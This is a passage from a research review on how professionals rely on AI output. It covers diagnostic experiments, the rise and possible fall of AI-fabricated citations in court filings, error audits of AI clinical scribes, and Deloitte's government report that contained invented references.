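Errors were also unusually common in this trial. Suppose a warning light flags 80% of wrong answers and 10% of right ones. If half the answers are wrong, as in the trial's flawed set, 89% of the warnings are justified. If only 2% are wrong, 14% are justified, and a doctor who obeys every warning will discard about six good answers for each bad one. A hospital that wants to copy the traffic light would first need to know how often the light flags correct advice and how often the hospital's own model errs.

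### Which explanations help doctors spot errors

An explanation of an AI's diagnosis gives the doctor something to check, but it can also make a wrong diagnosis more persuasive. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) asked 101 US radiologists to diagnose 20 published cases, each with a short description and at least one CT or MRI image. One group worked without AI. The others saw GPT-4's answer as a single diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of five possible diagnoses with short justifications, or a step-by-step argument for one diagnosis.

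Where the table gives a range, the two ends are the rates for correct and incorrect explanations.

| Format | GPT-4's accuracy | Gain over working without AI | Followed right diagnoses | Followed wrong diagnoses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single diagnosis | 75% | 5.0 points | 81–90% | 25–31% |
| List of five | 65% (first on list) | 2.5 points | 75–88% | 63–80% |
| Step by step | 80% | 12.2 points | 91–94% | 30% |

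Only the step-by-step group did significantly better than the group without AI. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that seeing the reasoning helped radiologists identify errors, and that the list may have narrowed their thinking to the five diagnoses on it.

The list result is worrying for high-stakes work because listing alternatives seems like the honest way to express uncertainty. The clinician Band and colleagues describe, who weighs condition A at 60% against B and C, needs such a list. But the list shown to the radiologists ranked the alternatives by likelihood without giving probabilities. A list with accurate probabilities might work better, but this experiment didn't test one.

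The case for step-by-step reasoning has two weaknesses. First, GPT-4 was more accurate in that format, so the radiologists received better advice. When Spitzer and colleagues looked only at cases in which all three formats were equally right or wrong, the benefit was no longer significant, though another analysis that adjusted statistically for correctness still favoured the format. Second, the step-by-step version gave a wrong diagnosis in only four of the 20 cases, so the 30% figure is based on very few patients.

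The radiologists may not have used the step-by-step reasoning to check the diagnosis at all. When the diagnosis was right, they followed it 91% of the time with a correct explanation and 94% of the time with an incorrect one. If they had been reading the explanations for flaws, the incorrect ones should have made some of them doubt the diagnosis.

### Doctors in a working hospital

Doctors may behave differently when they have a waiting room full of patients. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* (Tao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial with 111 specialists and 2,069 patients at two hospitals in western China. Two thirds of the patients talked to a chatbot before their appointment. The specialist then read the chatbot's report of their history, likely diagnoses and suggested tests before seeing them. For the other patients, the specialist saw only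 age and sex beforehand.

Consultations were 29% shorter when patients used the chatbot alone. Tao and colleagues then looked for signs that doctors were adopting the chatbot's conclusions. A classifier could barely distinguish notes on patients who had used it from notes on those who hadn't, and a comparison of five parts of the notes, including diagnosis and treatment, found no significant differences. The researchers call this compelling evidence that doctors did not directly adopt the chatbot's text.

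The trial is a weak test of over-reliance. The report appeared on the patient's phone so that doctors couldn't copy it into their notes, and many notes were blank. Where experts could compare the report with the note, the two usually agreed, but a doctor could have followed the report or reached the same diagnosis independently. The researchers planted no errors, so the trial can't show how doctors responded to a wrong suggestion.

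The doctors' feedback suggests the reports had some influence. Of the 72 who found the reports useful for their decisions, 63 named the preliminary diagnoses among the most valuable features. They spent an average of 15 seconds reading each report, which left little time to question it.

### Lawyers and compliance staff

Experiments like these on lawyers are much harder to find. *Why Avoid Generative Legal AI Systems?* (2026) argues that lawyers and judges are prone to over-reliance because they may see AI as efficient and impartial, but it supports this with theory and known failures rather than an experiment. *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025) reports what public defenders think of AI, which is useful for designing tools but doesn't measure how they respond to a wrong answer. *Supporting Humans in Evaluating AI Summaries of Legal Depositions* (2026) offers a practical way to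 show reviewers which facts a summary omits and which of its claims lack support. The trial with 127 law students compared AI tools, so it doesn't show how students respond to a confidence label or a citation.

The medical results may not apply to legal work, because a lawyer can confirm that a case exists more easily than a doctor can confirm a diagnosis. But checking that a case is described accurately is harder than checking that it exists. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, cites evidence that people defer more to a machine as its output becomes harder to verify. If lawyers and compliance officers do the same, they are more likely to accept a misdescribed judgment or regulation than an invented one.

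### What lay readers do with hedges

Experiments on the public are larger than those on professionals and separate the effects of different signals more cleanly. They are better evidence of how people interpret the signals, but a poor guide to how often a professional will be fooled, because the participants usually can't judge the answer from their own knowledge.

Steyvers and colleagues (2025), in *What large language models know and what people think they know*, compared models' internal confidence with how confident people were in the models' answers. People overestimated the accuracy of answers that came with the model's usual explanations. Longer explanations made them more confident even when the answers were no more accurate. When the researchers reworded the explanations to match the model's internal confidence, people's confidence became more realistic and they got better at telling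 right answers from wrong ones.

Small differences in the wording of a hedge also affect how much people rely on a model. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, describe a 2024 experiment by Kim and colleagues in which "I'm not sure, but..." made people rely less on a model when it was wrong. An impersonal statement that there was uncertainty was less effective. Both hedges tell the reader that the answer may be wrong, so developers can't assume that all accurate hedges are equally effective.

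### Labels, percentages and links

In the largest experiment, Warren and colleagues showed 5,151 US adults a screenshot of a chatbot answering a question about a houseplant, a physics problem or a drug dose. The answer was either right or wrong, and came with a confidence label, a percentage, source icons, source icons with confident or doubtful wording, or nothing extra. The confidence shown was unrelated to whether the answer was right.

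The type of indicator explained well under 1% of the variation in people's ratings, and it no longer affected trust once they learned whether the answer was correct. Among people who saw a confidence signal, an arbitrary high-confidence label raised the average accuracy rating only from 3.62 to 3.77 on a five-point scale. Whether the answer was actually correct made the same difference. One of the wrong answers recommended starting a blood-pressure drug at five times the correct dose.

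The experiment measured participants' opinions about a picture. They couldn't open the sources and didn't have to act on the answer. The results are therefore good evidence that the mere presence of a label or source icon has little effect, but they don't show what happens when people read the source.

*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) reports an experiment in which 308 people answered difficult factual questions with the help of prepared AI responses. Explanations made people more likely to rely on both right and wrong answers. Sources made them more likely to rely on right answers and less likely to rely on wrong ones, though sources increased reliance on right answers less than explanations did. People also relied less on wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself.

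This result and the dermatologists' results can both hold because the two experiments made different comparisons. The lay study compared answers with and without sources, and readers can catch a wrong answer when a source contradicts it. All the dermatologists saw sources, and the harm occurred when they thought a source supported a wrong answer. Sources can therefore help on average and still make the remaining errors more convincing.

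Warren and colleagues surveyed 1,000 regular chatbot users. Only 39 said they never verified answers, and 14 said they always did. To check answers, most looked things up online or reviewed the chatbot's sources. Asking the chatbot how confident it was ranked as one of the least common methods.

### Showing uncertainty word by word

Villavicencio and colleagues tested whether a more detailed display of uncertainty helps readers more than a single score. They gave 192 graduates without medical jobs eight hard medical questions, each with an AI answer, and half of the answers were wrong. One group saw only the answer. The others also saw one uncertainty score for the whole answer, a diagram with a score for each step of the argument, or red shading that was darker on words the model had given a lower probability. Everyone could open links or search the web.

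None of the displays significantly improved people's accuracy. Word-by-word shading, intended as a warning, raised agreement with the AI from 67% to 73%, perhaps because the unshaded words looked verified.

The diagram didn't change how often people agreed with the AI, but it made them check less. They opened links on 32% of questions, compared with 56% without any uncertainty display, and did fewer web searches. They were also less confident in their own answers. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that people judged the answer's reliability from the diagram instead of consulting outside sources. In a law firm, that would mean a partner studying the software's uncertainty display instead of opening the linked court judgment.

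The three displays used different methods to estimate uncertainty and looked quite different, so the amount of detail may not explain the results. Whichever display they saw, people often accepted wrong answers and rejected right ones. They accepted roughly half of the wrong answers, and without a display they rejected about one in six of the right ones.

Guidance on what to check may be more useful than a more precise confidence score. *U-Lens* (Mei, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents an interface that picks out doubtful passages, ranks them, explains why each might be wrong and suggests what to do about it. Eighteen people used it to check long answers that they couldn't check in full. They worked more efficiently than with ordinary confidence cues and found the task less demanding. The sample is small, but the task is closer to what professionals face than rating a screenshot is.

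### Does fluency itself cause over-reliance?

Many people who warn about language models assume that users accept errors because the text reads well. Sánchez calls this concern plausible but reports that none of the studies in his review tested it directly. He selected the studies alone and excluded preprints, so he may have missed one that did. NEJM Clinician introduces the trial of 44 doctors by asking how vulnerable physicians are to a "fluency trap", but the trial varied whether the advice was correct and did not vary how well it read.

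Other support for the idea in medicine is mostly opinion. Some of the German trainees interviewed for *Artificial intelligence and clinical reasoning* named fluent, plausible answers as a possible source of bias. *Large language models in emergency medicine education* attributes similar warnings to viewpoint and survey papers. Self-reports are a reasonable place to start, but people often don't know what persuades them.

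Professionals can over-rely on AI output even when it isn't fluent text. In an experiment that Sánchez describes, 27 radiologists rated mammograms with a suggested category from what they believed was a new AI product. Each suggestion was only a code on a standard scale. To build trust, the first ten suggestions were all correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. On those 12, the least experienced readers' accuracy fell from 80% to 20%, and the most experienced readers' fell from 82% to 46%. These drops are larger than any in the trials with language models, although the tasks differ too much for a direct comparison.

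The effect can also occur when the reader sees no words. In another study in the review, ten breast-screening readers used software that marked suspicious areas. Of the cancers the software had missed, they detected 71% without the software and 39% with it. This is an omission error, like overlooking a hazard that a model's draft leaves out, and better wording can't prevent it.

The source of advice may matter less than people assume. Sánchez cites an experiment in which doctors received the same wrong advice, attributed to either an AI system or a human expert. The advice harmed their accuracy about equally in both cases. Some apparent overtrust in AI may therefore be ordinary deference to advice when a doctor is unsure.

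Fluency could still make things worse. The strongest evidence comes from experiments with laypeople by Steyvers and colleagues, in which longer explanations raised confidence without improving accuracy. But a longer explanation also gives more reasons, so length isn't the same as fluency. In the radiology experiment, word count can't explain why radiologists followed wrong diagnoses far more often with GPT-4's lists than with its step-by-step arguments, since the lists averaged 209 words and the arguments 189.

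Greater confidence after using a language model can be at least partly justified, so it doesn't prove over-reliance. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, students became more confident after using a model, and they were also more likely than the control group to include the correct diagnosis among their top five (91% against 47%).

There is better evidence on the effects of expressed certainty than on those of fluency. "I'm not sure, but the dose is 100 mg" is as fluent as the same sentence without the hedge, yet lay readers respond differently to the two. A direct test of fluency would give doctors the same right and wrong diagnoses in polished prose, in clumsy prose and as bare labels, with the same reasons and stated confidence wherever the format allowed. Fluency would be a hazard if polished prose led doctors to follow wrong diagnoses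 more often but not correct ones. If it led them to follow both more often, clumsier writing would prevent some errors but also cause doctors to miss some correct diagnoses.

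## Are false citations in court filings becoming rarer?

In *Mata v. Avianca*, a personal injury suit against an airline in New York, the claimant's lawyers used ChatGPT for research and filed a brief citing at least six court decisions that did not exist. After the airline's lawyers told the court, the claimant's lawyers stood by the cases and submitted copies of the opinions, which ChatGPT had also written. In June 2023, Judge P. Kevin Castel fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000. He also made them write to their client and to each judge whose name appeared on a fake opinion, as Charlotin records in his public database, *AI Hallucination Cases*.

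Judge Castel attached one of the fake cases to his ruling as an example. According to UNC Law Library, Westlaw and Lexis, the two main American legal databases, both first loaded the fake case's text as ordinary case law, then removed it within days.

### What Charlotin counts

Charlotin lists decisions in which a court or tribunal found, or implied, that someone relied on material invented by AI. He doesn't include a case based only on an opponent's accusation, but he does include some decisions where nobody confirmed that AI was involved. He doesn't try to track every fake citation or every use of AI in court.

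An entry also doesn't mean that the court punished anyone, since the database includes warnings. Vaquill (2026), a company that sells US legal data, analysed the database on 12 October 2026, when it held 2,184 cases. Of the 1,492 American entries, 885 involved people representing themselves and 587 involved lawyers. Only 116 of those 587 recorded a professional sanction.

Within each case, Charlotin counts fabricated authorities, false quotations and misrepresented authorities separately. The table shows four entries about case law.

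| Case | Decided | Fabricated | Falsely quoted | Misrepresented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Mata v. Avianca* | June 2023 | 10 | 1 | 7 |
| *Coomer v. Lindell* | July 2025 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| *LaRoche v. Sterett* | November 2025 | – | 1 | – |
| *Matter of Matos* | November 2025 | – | – | 3 |

The last of these, in New York, contained no invented case and no false quotation, but the lawyer still received a public censure.

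Princeton CITP divides the errors more finely, into five types: a case that doesn't exist, a real citation under the wrong case name, a wrong page number, an inexact quotation, and a real case cited for something it doesn't hold. Anyone with a legal database can find the first two by looking up the citation. Finding the other three requires the text of the opinion. Some of these errors predate chatbots. While testing an automatic checker on appeal briefs from 2012 to 2021, the Princeton researchers found more than ten citation mistakes that the human authors had missed, such as volume 216 for volume 276. A wrong number alone is therefore poor evidence that a lawyer used AI.

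### The fall in 2026

By 23 November 2026, the database had grown to 2,334 cases, according to Robert. Charlotin had logged 462 for the first quarter of the year, 435 for the second, 376 for the third and 117 so far for the fourth. He attributes most of the decline to better models and tools.

The fourth-quarter drop looks large even for an unfinished quarter. By 23 November, 54 of the quarter's 92 days had passed. At the third quarter's pace, there would have been about 221 cases by then, 104 more than the actual count.

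Late additions could explain all of that. The database grew by 150 cases between 10 October and 23 November, more than the 117 it then held for the whole fourth quarter. If Robert's figures all date from the same day, at least 33 of the new entries were decisions from before October. The count for May suggests a bigger backlog. The total includes 944 cases from before 2026. Adding the first quarter of 2026 and a proportionate share of the second gives about 1,630 decisions up to 17 May, but the database Charlotin published that day had only 1,455, so he evidently found about 175 of them later.

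The third quarter may also be incomplete, though less so. The first two quarters have had the most time for cases to be added, and they differ by only 27 cases. Chance would often produce a gap of that size between two counts of about 450, even if the underlying rate hadn't changed. The safest reading is that the rapid growth of 2025 has stopped. Vaquill's count of American cases involving lawyers rose from 4 in 2023 to 14 in 2024 and 207 in 2025, and the count for 2026 had reached 361 by early October.

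Court decisions also come well after the filings they discuss. In one Delaware case, a lawyer filed a faulty brief in January 2026, the judge demanded an explanation in July, and the sanction came in November. A fall in decisions this autumn, if it's real, therefore reflects what lawyers filed last winter and spring more than the models they use now.

### How many filings used AI, and how many errors nobody caught

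A count of cases is hard to interpret without knowing how many filings involved AI. Stanford HAI's *AI Might Be Flooding State Court Houses* (2026) describes the best estimate, from researchers who used Charlotin's cases to calibrate software that detects AI-written text. They examined complaints, the documents that open a lawsuit, from four county courts. In Santa Clara County, California, the share with signs of AI drafting rose from almost none in 2022 to more than a third in 2026. KQED's *AI Is Drafting More Bay Area Lawsuits, Especially for People Without Lawyers* (2026), which excludes debt collection cases in both counties, gives a similar figure for San Francisco.

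One detector flagged between 10% and 98% of the same complaints as AI-written, depending on its settings, so the researchers needed filings known to be AI-written to calibrate it. Complaints mostly set out facts and cite fewer cases than briefs do, so they are an imperfect guide to the filings where false citations turn up.

Still, the trend helps Charlotin's argument that the typical filing has improved, which can be true even if the number of cases hasn't fallen. If AI-assisted filings rose by half while the number of cases stayed level, detected errors per AI-assisted filing would have fallen by a third.

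A false citation enters the database only if someone notices it and a judge then writes about it. In a late 2025 case, the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Pennsylvania found eight places where a motion misquoted an authority, cited one from an unsuitable jurisdiction, or relied on one that didn't support the point. The opposing party had flagged one false quotation, so the judge's staff would have missed most of the errors if they had relied on that party to find them.

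Counts of false citations also depend on publication, and cases are evidently easiest to miss in state courts. In early June 2026, Charlotin's data included about 340 state cases, while Lexis had labelled 216 and Westlaw 152, according to UNC Law Library. Their federal counts were much closer, at about 720, 673 and 645 respectively.

Detection may also be changing, which could raise or lower the count. Lawyers now have more reason to check their opponents' citations, as Barago (2026) urges in *Checking For AI Errors Is Now A Two-Way Street*, and this should expose more errors. But as false citations become routine, some judges may strike a bad brief without discussing AI, and Charlotin's count would miss those cases. Lawyers may also be removing more false citations before they file, in which case some of the improvement he credits to the models is due to lawyers' fear of fines.

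### Free chatbots and the British count

Princeton researchers gave eight generations of free ChatGPT models the same hundred or so legal drafting tasks and checked more than 8,000 of the resulting citations. Early versions of GPT-4o did much better than GPT-3.5, but the improvement didn't last. GPT-5.1 hallucinated 6.57% of its citations, a statistically significant increase.

At that rate, a brief with ten citations has about a 49% chance of containing at least one false one, and a brief with twenty has about a 74% chance. These figures assume that errors are independent. If errors cluster in certain briefs, fewer briefs are affected but each affected brief has more errors. Newer models also cite more cases per document, so even a constant error rate would put more false citations in front of judges.

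GPT-5.1 came out in November 2025, so the test can't show how the models of late 2026 perform. But it covers roughly the period when people were writing the filings behind many of this year's decisions, and it gives no sign that free models were improving then. This weakens Charlotin's explanation, at least for people without lawyers, who make up most of his American entries and probably rely more on free tools than law firms, which can pay for better ones. Quarterly counts that separated the two groups could test this. If improvements in paid tools are responsible, cases involving lawyers should fall first.

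British cases of false citations seem to be accumulating faster than before. Matthew Lee, a barrister, knew of two or three in February 2025. His list of cases had 76 entries on 3 September 2026 (Lee (2026), in *76 UK Cases of AI Hallucinated/False Citations*) and 100 on 28 October (Lee (2026), in *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*). He added about four a month between February 2025 and September 2026, and about 13 a month in the next eight weeks.

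Lee writes that he wrongly expected better technology to have largely solved the problem by now. But his list is weak evidence against a worldwide fall in false citations. It includes suspected and disputed errors as well as confirmed ones, and the total is based on when he added each entry rather than when the court decided the case. Twenty-four cases is also few compared with Charlotin's hundreds. About 64% of Lee's entries involve people or companies without a lawyer, 18% involve lawyers, and the rest are mixed or unclear.

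### Are subtler errors taking over?

A Texas Lawyer article of 16 November 2026, which Robert links to, suggests in its headline that subtler errors may be replacing fake citations. There is good reason to expect this, because retrieval and citation look-ups catch many invented cases but miss false descriptions of real ones. Advocate's *How AI introduces errors into your documents* explains that a quick skim of such a case may confirm only that it is about a related area of law.

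Careless corrections can make obvious errors harder to spot. In *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*, an Oregon case that Vaquill summarises, lawyers deleted fake cases from a filing but kept the statements of law that the cases had supposedly supported. The court called this a coverup.

Subtler errors are easy to find in recent filings. UIC Law Library's *Flood of AI-Related Sanctions Persist* (2026) reports that a brief for the Chicago Housing Authority misrepresented the law in 14 places, and that a court ordered one lawyer to pay $10,000 and the firm $49,500 towards the other side's fees. In May 2026, three lawyers in a case about federal layoffs apologised for false quotations in a motion that one of them had drafted with Claude (Bloomberg Government's *Lawyers Apologize for Fake AI Quotes in Trump Mass Layoffs Case* (2026)).

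Lawyers still cite invented cases, though. In a 2026 appeal in Washington, DC, a bank's lawyer admitted that four authorities in her brief did not exist. She had found them with Google's AI search and never checked them, ComplexDiscovery reports. A lawyer for the insurer State Farm filed several motions with nonexistent cases and false quotations, according to Law360's *State Farm Attorney Sanctioned $999.99 For AI Hallucinations*. The judge set the fine one cent below the amount that would have required a report to the State Bar of California.

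Nor are subtle errors new. Charlotin's entry for *Mata* lists seven misrepresented authorities along with the ten fabricated ones, but hardly anyone remembers them.

Saying that subtle errors are "taking the place of" invented cases could mean that they make up a larger share of the problem or that they are becoming more common. Suppose courts catch 100 filings with invented cases and 40 with misdescribed ones in one year, then 50 and 40 in the next. The share with misdescribed cases rises from 29% to 44%, although the number of such filings stays the same.

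Charlotin's labels would allow a count of each type by quarter, but Robert's totals combine them. Even separate counts would probably miss many misdescriptions. Lawyers were overstating holdings long before ChatGPT, so a judge who spots an exaggerated one may treat it as ordinary bad advocacy and never mention AI. The most convincing test would be to read every case cited in a random sample of briefs from each quarter. Until someone does that, a fall in invented cases per AI-assisted filing is only plausible, and nobody knows whether misdescribed cases are rising or falling.

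### Real cases, invented law

*Leiske v. Kidd*, the Delaware case that took from January to November, shows how a misdescribed authority can go uncorrected even after the other side has complained about it. The case was a dispute over paying legal fees in advance, in the Court of Chancery, which hears the state's corporate cases. The judge's order of 1 July sets out the sequence of events (Will, 2026, *Kevin Leiske et al. v. Robert Gregory Kidd et al*).

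On 22 January the plaintiffs filed a brief. Five days later, the defendants pointed out that it contained fictitious citations, false quotations and invented statements of law. The plaintiffs' lawyer replied the next day that he had used generative AI to revise the text. He blamed an oversight in a paralegal's review and filed a corrected version.

The correction removed the quotation marks but kept the false statements. For instance, the corrected brief still cited *Perconti v. Thornton Oil Corp.* to show that Delaware courts recognise that fiduciaries (people such as directors, who must act in a company's interests) almost always have a financial stake aligned with the company's. *Perconti* is a real Delaware decision from 2002, but it contains no such statement and concerns the use of company money for personal benefit.

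When the defendants objected again, the lawyer said that the authorities "are real" and supported his arguments. He accused the defendants of seeking an advantage and complained that they hadn't discussed the errors with him before telling the court. Vice Chancellor Lori Will replied in her order that there was nothing to negotiate about false citations.

According to Brinsa (2026), in *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case*, the lawyer chaired his firm's AI subcommittee and was leading a pilot of Perplexity Enterprise, an AI search tool. He left the citation check to a junior lawyer and a paralegal, and did not check the authorities himself before filing. On 13 November, Will ordered him to pay $2,500 but did not penalise the firm. His clients had already won the fee dispute in February.

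Opposing lawyers exposed the false description of *Perconti* by reading the corrected brief closely and writing to the court a second time. An opponent with less money, or one without a lawyer, might well have accepted the correction.

### Errors from specialist legal tools

People whose filings contained hallucinations had most often used chatbots, according to the news agency AFP's *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026). But products made for lawyers have been involved too. In *United States v. Farris*, which a federal appeals court decided in April 2026, the lawyer admitted using Westlaw's CoCounsel. The court warned that errors remain a risk even when a trusted legal technology company provides the tool.

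Courts usually don't find out which tool was responsible. Among Vaquill's 587 American entries involving lawyers, 466 list the tool only as "implied" or "unidentified", and 117 name a tool. About 57 of those mention ChatGPT or another GPT model, and roughly 30 to 40 mention a legal product. Several entries name more than one tool. Charlotin's database lists seven for *Coomer v. Lindell*, including Westlaw's AI, so the false citations in that case can't be traced to any one of them.

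These numbers don't show which tools are safer, because nobody knows how many filings lawyers prepared with each. Legal products account for perhaps 30% of the entries that name a tool, but whether that is a good or bad record depends on how much of their research lawyers do with them. Lawyers may also be more willing to name a respected legal product than to admit to using a free chatbot. When Stanford researchers tested such products in 2024, they found hallucinations, though fewer than with a general model working without search.

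### Prosecutors and judges

False citations from a prosecutor can keep someone in jail. In Nevada County, California, prosecutors seeking to detain a defendant before trial filed a brief that misread the state constitution, according to the defendant's lawyer, cited in the ABA Journal. The district attorney initially admitted AI errors in one brief, in a different case. The office later acknowledged inaccurate AI-generated material in four cases and traced significant citation errors to two deputies over about four weeks in 2025, Government Technology reports. In August 2026, a state appeals court announced plans to appoint a referee to take evidence on possible sanctions, according to *Holding Prosecutors Accountable for Using Erroneous Legal Citations* by Civil Rights Corps, a non-profit that represents defendants and had asked for a referee.

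The California Public Defenders Association argues that prosecutors' mistakes are less likely to come to light, CalMatters reports. The Nevada County case fits that view, since prosecutors admitted more mistakes only as defence lawyers kept investigating. In a federal civil case about military health benefits, the claimant, who happened to be a lawyer, spotted a government lawyer's false quotations and misstated holdings (Law360's *Judge Publicly Scolds 'Disgraced' Ex-Prosecutor For AI Errors*).

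A senior prosecutor in England cited an invented case to the High Court this autumn. The case came from an AI answer that appeared during an internet search, according to a Guardian report quoted in the blog post *AI 'hallucinations' in court?* (guestposter, 2026). Lawyers can therefore pick up an invented case without choosing to use a chatbot. The two judges called her explanation unsatisfactory.

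When a judge accepts a false citation, it becomes part of a ruling. In 2025, a Georgia appeals court threw out a trial judge's order in favor of someone who seemed to have relied on fake AI-generated cases, as Belanger (2025) reports in *It's "frighteningly likely" many US courts will overlook AI errors, expert says*. It appears to be the first known ruling of its kind. Neither the lawyer who filed the false citations nor the judge who was supposed to check them had caught them, and by then the losing side could correct them only by appealing.

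## Errors in clinical notes, compliance work and safety analysis

Hospitals, consultancies and engineering firms rarely publish their mistakes the way courts do. A wrong sentence in a clinical note stays in the patient's record, and a hazard analysis usually stays inside the company that paid for it. Most of the evidence therefore comes from researchers who re-create the work under test conditions or from outsiders who happen to read a published report closely.

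### How a conversation becomes a clinical note

An AI scribe is software that listens to a consultation and drafts the doctor's note. Speech recognition turns the recording into a transcript. A language model then picks out what seems clinically relevant, sorts it under headings such as history, examination and plan, and writes it up for the doctor to edit and sign. *For the record*, a review of the technology in dentistry and wider healthcare, distinguishes transcription, which only has to match what people said, from deciding what to leave out, which takes clinical judgement.

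When doctors talk, they often hedge, think aloud, offer alternatives and change their minds, whereas a clinical note is short and consists mostly of plain statements. A model that condenses the conversation into a note can easily lose a "maybe" or an "if". The table gives examples from *One note in three*, an audit of three commercial AI scribes by Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026).

| In the consultation | In the scribe's draft |
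|---|---|
| The doctor still had to arrange a heart tracing (ECG) | ECG performed in clinic today |
| The doctor offered a choice of two antibiotics | Two prescriptions issued |
| The patient's answer about allergies was inaudible | A definite aspirin allergy |
| The doctor suggested a thumb splint, then changed to a wrist brace | Thumb splint applied |
| The doctor said the symptoms suggested gastroenteritis | Advice for gastroenteritis, but no diagnosis |

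In the first four rows, the draft is more definite than the conversation. In the last row, the draft omits the doctor's tentative diagnosis, so the advice has no stated reason. The invented allergy could be the most dangerous error, because the patient had chest pain and a later doctor might withhold aspirin during a heart attack.

Two of the three scribes also added physical examinations to their notes of telephone calls. In one call, the doctor said they would normally examine the patient but couldn't. The draft note still had an examination section describing the rash, and anyone who read it later would assume a doctor had seen the rash.

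### How many notes contain errors

Fox and colleagues ran 142 consultations through the three scribes and collected 565 notes. The consultations included recordings of British doctors with actors as patients, American clinic visits, and scenarios the researchers wrote. An AI model searched the notes and flagged 5,898 possible errors as important enough to review. The researchers then used two models from different developers to look for reasons to reject each one, and a third model to settle disagreements. The remaining 618 findings came from 177 notes, or 31.3% of the total.

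The scribes had no access to patient records, which in a real clinic would often supply the patient's name and sex. Excluding the invented identities and dates lowers the share of notes with an error to 24.8%. The models filtered out most minor errors, then graded about three quarters of the remaining findings as likely to affect care or safety, so that proportion doesn't apply to scribe errors in general.

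The human checks were small. A physician on the research team upheld 20 of 21 findings that the models had kept, and an outside clinician upheld 12 of 12. But the two also judged all 13 of the rejected candidates they saw to be real errors. Either the models rejected real errors or clinicians tend to agree with whatever a checker shows them.

At the University of California, Davis, 31 physicians used an AI scribe for 7,545 notes on real patients in the summer of 2024. In *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, Taylor, Jost and colleagues (2026) report the physicians' ratings of 356 drafts of their own notes. The physicians found omissions in 18%, invented content in 11.5%, and real remarks that the scribe had misattributed or shouldn't have included in 9.3%. In one draft, the scribe wrote that the patient should take a drug for a month, although the doctor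 had said to continue it only under certain conditions. In another, it added an instruction to start aspirin for ankle pain.

The physicians thought that 19 of the drafts, or 5.3%, contained an error that could cause serious harm if left uncorrected. If the rated drafts were typical, the scribe produced about 400 such drafts in two months. It is unknown how many of those errors survived review. In the 960 notes with editing data from the scribe's maker, physicians changed a median of 9% of the words and left about one note in seven unchanged. Many of those notes may have needed no edits, since two thirds of the rated drafts had no reported problem.

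The physicians had volunteered for the pilot and typically rated each draft about four hours after the visit. They could report an omission only if they remembered the missing detail, so 18% is probably too low.

### Why the error rate depends on the reviewer

The two studies found similar rates of problems, though the match is partly luck. About 32% of the drafts at Davis had some reported problem, compared with 31.3% in the audit, which found omissions in 15.4% of notes. When Fox and colleagues reviewed a fifth of their notes again, they kept the same candidate errors but told one of the models to accept as an error anything a reasonable reviewer would want corrected. The share of notes with an error rose from 27.8% to 96.5%. Strictness matters here as much as it did for the verifiers that judged citations.

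An audit that counts only indisputable errors will report few of the cases in which a scribe made a doctor sound too sure by writing a plan or possibility as done or definite. A search for such cases found 552 candidates, but only 25 survived strict review, the lowest share of any error type. Wrong doses and measurements survived seven times as often. A reviewer can check a disputed dose against the transcript, but whether "we could try" justifies "will start" is a matter of opinion.

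The balance between omissions and inventions also varies. In earlier audits that Fox and colleagues reviewed, omissions made up between 54% and 86% of errors, compared with 23% in their own. *Vision-Enabled AI scribes reduce omissions in clinical conversations* reports a test on simulated medication histories in which a scribe that could also see the medicine packets got 46 of 2,160 items wrong. Only ten of those errors were omissions. In one of the others, the scribe recorded a prawn allergy as "nil known". That is worse than leaving the line blank, because the next doctor would assume that somebody had asked about allergies and the patient had reported none.

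*Knowledge Graph-Augmented Ambient AI for Clinical Note Generation* (2026) cites a widely quoted omission rate of 3.45% and hallucination rate of 1.47% as a sign that omissions are more common. The two percentages aren't directly comparable, because the work behind them counted omissions as a share of transcript sentences and hallucinations as a share of note sentences. Fox and colleagues point out that this work has ties to a vendor.

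Doctors' own notes also contain errors, and *Feasibility of Tailoring Artificial Intelligence–Assisted Ambient Scribes for Intensive Care Unit Rounds* describes omissions as particularly common in existing intensive care records. Comparisons of AI and human notes conflict. According to *For the record*, AI notes score well for organisation and thoroughness, and reviewers often prefer them. But in the largest side-by-side test that Fox and colleagues know of, thirty raters who didn't know who had written each note scored notes from eleven AI scribe products below notes by eighteen people on every measure. Neither result shows whether patients are safer when an AI scribe is used.

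### Deloitte's report for the Australian government

Errors in a company's internal compliance memo are unlikely to become public, but published consultancy reports are easier to examine. The Australian government paid Deloitte A$440,000 for one such report, a review of the computer system that automatically penalises welfare recipients. Chris Rudge, who researches health and welfare law at Sydney University, said the report was effectively an audit of the department's legal compliance.

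Deloitte's 237-page report appeared in July 2025. Rudge found up to 20 errors in it, the Associated Press reported in Newsday (2025). The report cited academic papers that don't exist and included an invented quotation from a federal judge. Rudge first became suspicious when he saw a book attributed to Lisa Burton Crawford, a law professor at his university. He had never heard of the book, and its title was outside her field. A reader who didn't know her work would have had no reason to doubt the citation.

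Rudge alerted the media. In October, the department published a corrected version, which disclosed that the authors had used a generative AI system, Azure OpenAI. The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (2025) described the changes as "a small number of corrections to references and footnotes", although they included removing invented quotations attributed to the judge. It said the report's substance and recommendations were unchanged. Deloitte didn't answer when the Associated Press asked whether AI had caused the errors.

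Deloitte refunded A$97,587, less than a quarter of its fee, according to the Australian Greens' press release *Greens slam Deloitte's unethical behaviour and measly refund over AI report bungle*. In a letter of apology to the department, Deloitte (2025) accepted that "appropriate review and oversight processes were not followed". The department replaced the corrected version with another on 3 February 2026, according to its page for the *Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review* (2025).

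Deloitte Canada had a similar problem with a health staffing report for a provincial government. According to Fortune (2025), the report cited invented papers to support cost-effectiveness analyses and credited real researchers with work they hadn't done. Deloitte Canada said it stood behind the recommendations. That may be reasonable if they rest on other evidence, but a client can't tell which ones depended on the invented papers without redoing part of the analysis.

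### KPMG's report on AI

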